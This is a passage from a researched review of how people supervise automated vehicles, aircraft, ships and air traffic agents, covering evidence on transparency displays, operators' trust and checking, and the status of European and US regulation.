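Any extra vigilance may also fade quickly. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that let them watch videos on a tablet. During one drive of about 15 minutes, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers who experienced the swerves early watched the road more afterwards but soon went back to the video, and they watched the road no more at the end of the drive than at the start. Their trust fell at once and took longer to recover.

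Those drivers had not expected practice failures, and people who knew one could come at any moment might stay alert longer. A control room would also need to ensure that nobody acted on a planted diversion or dismissed a real emergency as a test. Training in a simulator avoids that danger, but it partly teaches operators to expect failures in the simulator.

### Checking only the costly decisions

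Operators could also check only the decisions where a mistake would be serious. This remedy has the most direct evidence of the three, because researchers have varied the stakes and recorded whether people checked.

In the calculator experiment by Loft and colleagues, higher stakes led people to verify more advice and reject more of the wrong advice, although Tatasciore and colleagues later found that the same kind of incentive had no effect on accuracy. The extra checking came with a higher workload. High stakes also slowed decisions, but the more transparent display removed that delay and reduced checking overall. Loft and colleagues count the faster decisions as a benefit, but a supervisor deciding whether to divert an aircraft may be better off slowing down when the stakes are high.

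Ebinger and colleagues had drivers complete a low-risk drive in sunshine and then a high-risk one in heavy rain, with half their pay supposedly at stake. In the high-risk drive, they looked at the video 27% of the time, down from 42%, and took manual control an average of 3.3 times, up from 1.3. But the car also swerved slightly four times during that drive, so the drivers could see signs that the automation was performing poorly as well as reasons a failure would matter. A planner that has failed to account for a storm may show no such signs.

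Checking only high-stakes decisions reduces the operator's total work but does not necessarily make each check more likely to find an error. If 20 decisions in 1,000 are high-stakes, the operator checks for 200 seconds instead of 2.8 hours. But if those decisions go wrong no more often than the rest, the operator still makes 1,000 checks for every error found, spread over 50,000 decisions. In the attention model, the checks have more value but no more expectancy. They would find errors more often if high-stakes decisions were also the difficult ones, which is plausible for diversions around thunderstorms. If one in 50 of these decisions were wrong, an operator would find an error for every eight minutes of checking.

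An employer could require a check before every diversion. The check would still need information from outside the planner to catch a hidden fault. Loft's participants were free to skip the calculator, so their behaviour doesn't show whether people would carry out a compulsory check carefully after finding nothing in hundreds of earlier ones.

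## Whether laboratory results hold for people who supervise real aircraft

Professional operators would have to perform a compulsory check, but most of the evidence so far comes from students. The students' task also differed from supervising real aircraft. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, for example, each student chose between two vehicles and then learned which choice was right. A remote supervisor may watch an aircraft fly itself for an hour without intervening and never learn whether that was correct.

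### Judging a plan and monitoring a flight

| | Choosing a vehicle in the laboratory | Supervising a flight |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a decision | A new plan appears | Often nothing, so the supervisor has to notice a problem |
| Options | Plan A or Plan B | Wait, ask for another plan, change the route or take control |
| Doing nothing | Not one of the options | The usual way of accepting |
| Right answer | One, which the experimenter fixed beforehand | Often unclear, even afterwards |
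| Feedback | After every mission | Rare and sometimes misleading |

In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues found promising effects of transparency when people responded to proposals and when they supervised automation and could take over. They found no clear pattern when people only monitored, which is what supervisors do for most of their day.

Monitoring is also harder to score, because hit rates and correct rejection rates require a list of decisions, and a flight has no such list. A researcher could divide the flight into short windows and count each one without an intervention as an acceptance, but the result would depend on the length of the windows. Suppose a supervisor watches three aircraft for eight hours, intervenes needlessly twice per shift and, over many shifts, misses half of the faults. Ten-second windows give 8,640 decisions per shift and a d′ of about 3.5, while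 one-minute windows give 1,440 decisions and a d′ of about 3.0 for the same behavior. Missed faults, needless interventions per hour and the time taken to intervene are easier to interpret.

Feedback from real operations can also mislead. In the earlier cargo example, a bad diversion destroyed the aircraft one time in 100 and otherwise did no harm. If one diversion in 100 is bad, a supervisor who accepts them all will see an average of one crash in 10,000 diversions. The planner's outcomes make it look 99.99% reliable, although only 99% of its diversions are right. Students who learn the right answer after every mission are much less likely to overestimate the planner in this way, so experiments with them may understate how far trust can exceed the autonomy's capability after years of uneventful flights.

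Evidence from working crews is scarce. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* examines the two crashes partly because the literature lacks accounts of crews' experience with such automation in service. The Wisk and NASA simulation came close to the real job but did not count wrong acceptances, and the write-up of the Army aviator study is inconsistent with the averages it reports. Several other studies of trained people each provide only part of the missing evidence.

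### What professionals take from a display

Training could make a transparency display more useful, because a professional knows that the planner should account for crosswind. A student who does not know this may not notice that the planner has left it out.

A study of ship navigators provides some support for this. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of software that keeps a ship from colliding or running aground. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the software's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

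Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, increased their workload and slowed them down whichever display they had, but greater transparency cancelled out its effect on how well they understood the software's reasoning. A more transparent display did not similarly offset the effects of time pressure on students choosing vehicles, though time pressure and complex traffic are different kinds of difficulty.

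The way the researchers developed the display may have contributed to the result. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, they observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work before designing the interface, and five navigators took part in workshops to develop it. The result is therefore better evidence for a display designed around what professionals need to know than for explanation panels in general.

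The navigators took longer to understand the software's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical settings. During ten extra seconds of reading, a ship at 20 knots would travel about 100 metres, while an air taxi at 120 knots would travel about 600. The navigators also only had to interpret the software's output, so although they understood it better with a fuller display, the experiment does not establish that they would have overruled a bad manoeuvre more often.

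Results from licensed nuclear crews were more mixed. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports the control room experiments mentioned earlier. Transparency helped crews with the automation of individual components, but not with software that carried out whole procedures and had its own separate displays.

An uncrewed aircraft has more in common with the procedure software, since its autonomy carries out a long sequence of actions while the supervisor watches. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that transparency works for this kind of automation. But the procedure experiment changed both the automation and where the information appeared, so either could explain the result. Moving the information onto the main map could help if the separate displays were the problem, but it would do little good if people find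 it inherently harder to follow an agent that runs everything.

Nuclear operators also work in crews, so one person can study the automation while another watches the plant, whereas a person supervising three aircraft alone has to study the automation and watch the aircraft.

The direct way to find out whether student results carry over is to test students and professional operators on the same task. *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* reports simulator experiments with nautical students and licensed navigators. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, collects data from novices and formerly licensed operators, partly because much of the existing research on novices comes from laboratories outside the nuclear field. Its programme covers human performance in general rather than transparency displays, but aviation researchers could copy the approach.

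### What experienced people base their trust on

Air traffic controllers already supervise many aircraft they do not fly. In the report *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (November 2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while watching two software agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans only its next instruction. The other, Falcon, works out the best routes for all the aircraft together. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the other traffic that limited its options. Falcon's display also drew its plans, and both agents' displays included a running list of recent instructions.

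The controllers used the circles to check whether the agent was focusing on the right aircraft. In one case, Hawk treated two aircraft as a potential conflict because one was 12 knots faster and catching up with the other. At that rate the gap closes by one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered the risk negligible. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation.

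A controller could object to both decisions without thinking that anyone was in danger. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust, because controllers also expect it to meet their professional standards. Experiments that score each plan as right or wrong don't measure whether it meets those standards. A supervisor might accept that a diversion to airport B is safe but lose trust in the planner because a competent pilot would have turned 20 minutes earlier.

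Whether such distrust is justified depends on what people rely on the autonomy to do. If it only has to keep aircraft apart, a controller who rejects it as overcautious is making the mistake of disuse, but needless instructions are a fault if it also has to keep traffic moving.

The controllers could recognise the agent's errors without an experimenter's feedback by comparing its decisions with what they would have done. One described growing more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Such comparisons may partly make up for the lack of feedback in real operations, but only while the supervisor knows the job well enough to judge independently. Someone who only ever watches may find that ability hard to maintain.

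More information did not always make this easier. The controllers valued Falcon's complete plans but found them a lot to interpret, and Hawk's simpler behaviour was easier to follow. These findings are preliminary. The controllers were observing traffic they were not responsible for, and Procter and colleagues report their comments but not how many controllers took part or how many good and bad instructions they would have accepted.

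Wilson, Long and colleagues tried to measure trained operators' trust more formally in an Army experiment, reported in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022). They recruited 22 qualified drone operators with an average of 878 flight hours. Each operator spent an hour in the Army's simulator, controlling the sensors of a Gray Eagle drone while looking for a person in a crowded area. An automated aid also reported the locations of enemy armoured vehicles, and the operator had to confirm or deny each report. The aid was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the rest. The experiment did not include a transparency display.

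The researchers wanted a dependable way to raise or lower trust in later studies. Based on earlier research, they expected the change in accuracy to shift trust by one standard deviation. The actual difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations, and neither of two trust questionnaires showed a reliable difference between the groups.

This does not show that experienced operators ignore reliability. Because of the pandemic, the experiment recruited only 22 people instead of the planned 34. With 11 in each group, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large effect the researchers expected. The operators also seem to have noticed the difference in accuracy. Those with the better aid agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it rather than themselves when unsure.

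The task may also have given the Army operators little reason to trust or distrust the aid, because an operator who personally checks every report is not very vulnerable to a false one. Participants in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues trusted the more reliable Recommender more, but they had training and feedback to guide them, whereas the Army operators had to work out the aid's reliability for themselves.

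Wilson and colleagues also report that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. All sessions took place in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The evidence for this fatigue effect is weak, because dividing 22 people by both accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average. Still, whether fatigue changes how much accuracy affects trust is relevant to remote supervisors, who will also work long shifts, and daytime experiments with students cannot answer that question.

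Experienced operators can still undertrust automation. Wilson and colleagues describe operators of the Army's smaller Shadow drone who reject its highly reliable automatic landing system and land manually, although this requires a long checklist and creates more opportunities for error. Unlike students, professionals who can do the job by hand have an alternative to the autonomy.

### When supervisors step in

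*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare look at trust in a real aircraft. It analyses about 200 hours of flight tests between 2021 and 2023. The aircraft was a two-seat aeroplane that the Canadian company Ribbit had fitted with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land it. Some flights had a safety pilot on board, and others had a remote pilot at a ground station.

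Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment. They also estimated their threshold, the level of trust they had needed to leave the software in control. In this model, a person intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust.

An override can therefore happen without any loss of trust. During takeoff, the threshold rose as the aircraft gathered speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the autonomy. In cruise, trust slowly increased as the software flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot. The threshold was highest during landing. On the ground, where everyone considered the risk low, a pilot sometimes took over only because the software taxied too gently. An analyst who saw that intervention in a flight log could easily mistake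 the pilot's impatience for doubt about safety.

Feeling a sudden nose-down movement just after takeoff also made pilots distrust the software, even when the movement was safe. Pilots accepted more violent test manoeuvres when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. A supervisor on the ground cannot feel the aircraft move, which could prevent some needless overrides but also removes a source of information independent of the display.

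The trust estimates call for caution because they come from five people looking back at their own tests, and several of the paper's authors work for Ribbit. The five inferred trust partly from events such as disengagements and the pilot's body language, so the estimates cannot independently explain why pilots disengaged the autonomy. Wang and colleagues did not compare displays, and they say models of this kind cannot yet make detailed numerical predictions.

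A study of automated road vehicles comes closer to testing a display during monitoring. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, recruited 24 people to act as remote operators. In four 15-minute sessions, each person watched video recordings of three, five, seven or nine vehicles. They had to notice when a vehicle was stuck and hand it over to an imaginary colleague, and nobody proposed a plan to them.

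For each vehicle, the screen showed the view ahead, a timer that ran while the vehicle was stationary, a message explaining why it had stopped, and a coloured border. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds, meaning the vehicle had stopped, but probably only briefly. Bogg and Birrell left out the amber alert in the last event for one vehicle in each session, and expected participants to miss more vehicles that needed help.

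Participants instead stepped in more often when the alert was missing, whether or not the vehicle needed help. In signal detection terms, the alert seems to have shifted their bias toward leaving vehicles alone, including some that they should have helped. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert made the vehicle seem aware of its situation. Explanations of a plan can reassure people in the same way.

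Participants followed the messages even more closely. They intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle signalled for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. This is efficient if vehicles can detect when they are stuck, but one that fails to detect a problem is unlikely to get help.

Participants became impatient without updates, and the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of all unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, when participants could not see whether boarding was progressing. Several asked for a camera inside the vehicle or regular updates. They lacked information about what was happening at the vehicle, which a longer explanation of the software's reasoning might not have provided.

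Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when everything is going as expected and send no message when its confidence is low. A software crash would also stop the confirmations and prompt the operator to look. However, a vehicle with high confidence in a wrong assessment would keep sending them.

The participants were not professional operators, and their decisions had no consequences. The alert was missing only at the end of a session, so tiredness or practice could also have contributed to the extra interventions. A more basic limitation is that problems can be harder to notice in aircraft than in cars. A stationary car is an obvious sign that something may be wrong, but an aircraft flying steadily towards the wrong airport looks much like one flying towards the right one.

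### What regulators ask displays to show

Regulators have good reason to care about what operators can see. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the 737 MAX's developers and the regulator as evidence that keeping MCAS hidden from pilots was a deliberate design choice. However, most of the European and American texts relevant to displays that explain an uncrewed aircraft's autonomy are still guidance or proposals.

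| Text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law since August 2024, with duties phased in |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance from March 2024 |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Proposed guidance from June 2026 |
| EASA's specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Proposal from November 2025 |
| FAA's Part 108, on drone flights beyond visual line of sight | Proposal from August 2025, with the final rule under review |

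In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) describes transparency as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. It says the amount of explanation should suit the safety risk and the situation in which people use the system. EASA also wants operators to have a workable role, with training, alerts and ways to override the system and recover from problems. It warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

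The paper suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An authority that asks this might request evidence about reliance, but the paper does not specify a test of whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice, or a minimum score.

In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications meant to carry the AI Act's requirements into aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said a second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

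In the United States, Part 108 would replace case-by-case permission with a standard framework for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final version since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December. Until the FAA issues the rule, Part 108 sets no requirements for what displays must show.

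The proposal relies less on human judgement than EASA's approach does. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, companies running higher-risk operations would need a certificate, a safety management system and a training programme. They would also have to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator. DroneXL's *new faa drone rules part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's argument that neither needs a pilot's certificate, because the industry increasingly depends on technology instead of human intervention for safe flight. The certificate, management system and training programme can be useful, but none of them measures whether a coordinator can tell a good plan from a bad one.

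Flight coordinators would give high-level commands through simplified interfaces. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports that industry groups and drone companies object because this effectively rules out direct manual control. A coordinator who distrusts a diversion could order a different one, but the same autonomy would have to carry it out, so the new order would not fix a fault in a sensor or in the software that flies the aircraft.

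The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. If a drone detects traffic only from position broadcasts, its supervisor's display would not show such an aircraft, even if the pilot failed to give way. In January the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

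A technical standard could be more specific than either regulator. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues described P7001, a draft standard from the engineering body IEEE that would define measurable levels of transparency for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the public. A manufacturer could use it to show how much a system reveals. But the standard would assess the system and not operators' decisions, so operators might still accept the system's errors.

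EASA says that AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. This principle covers tools in general and not specifically the autonomy that flies an aircraft, but the safety of any exemption based on human checking depends on how well people check.
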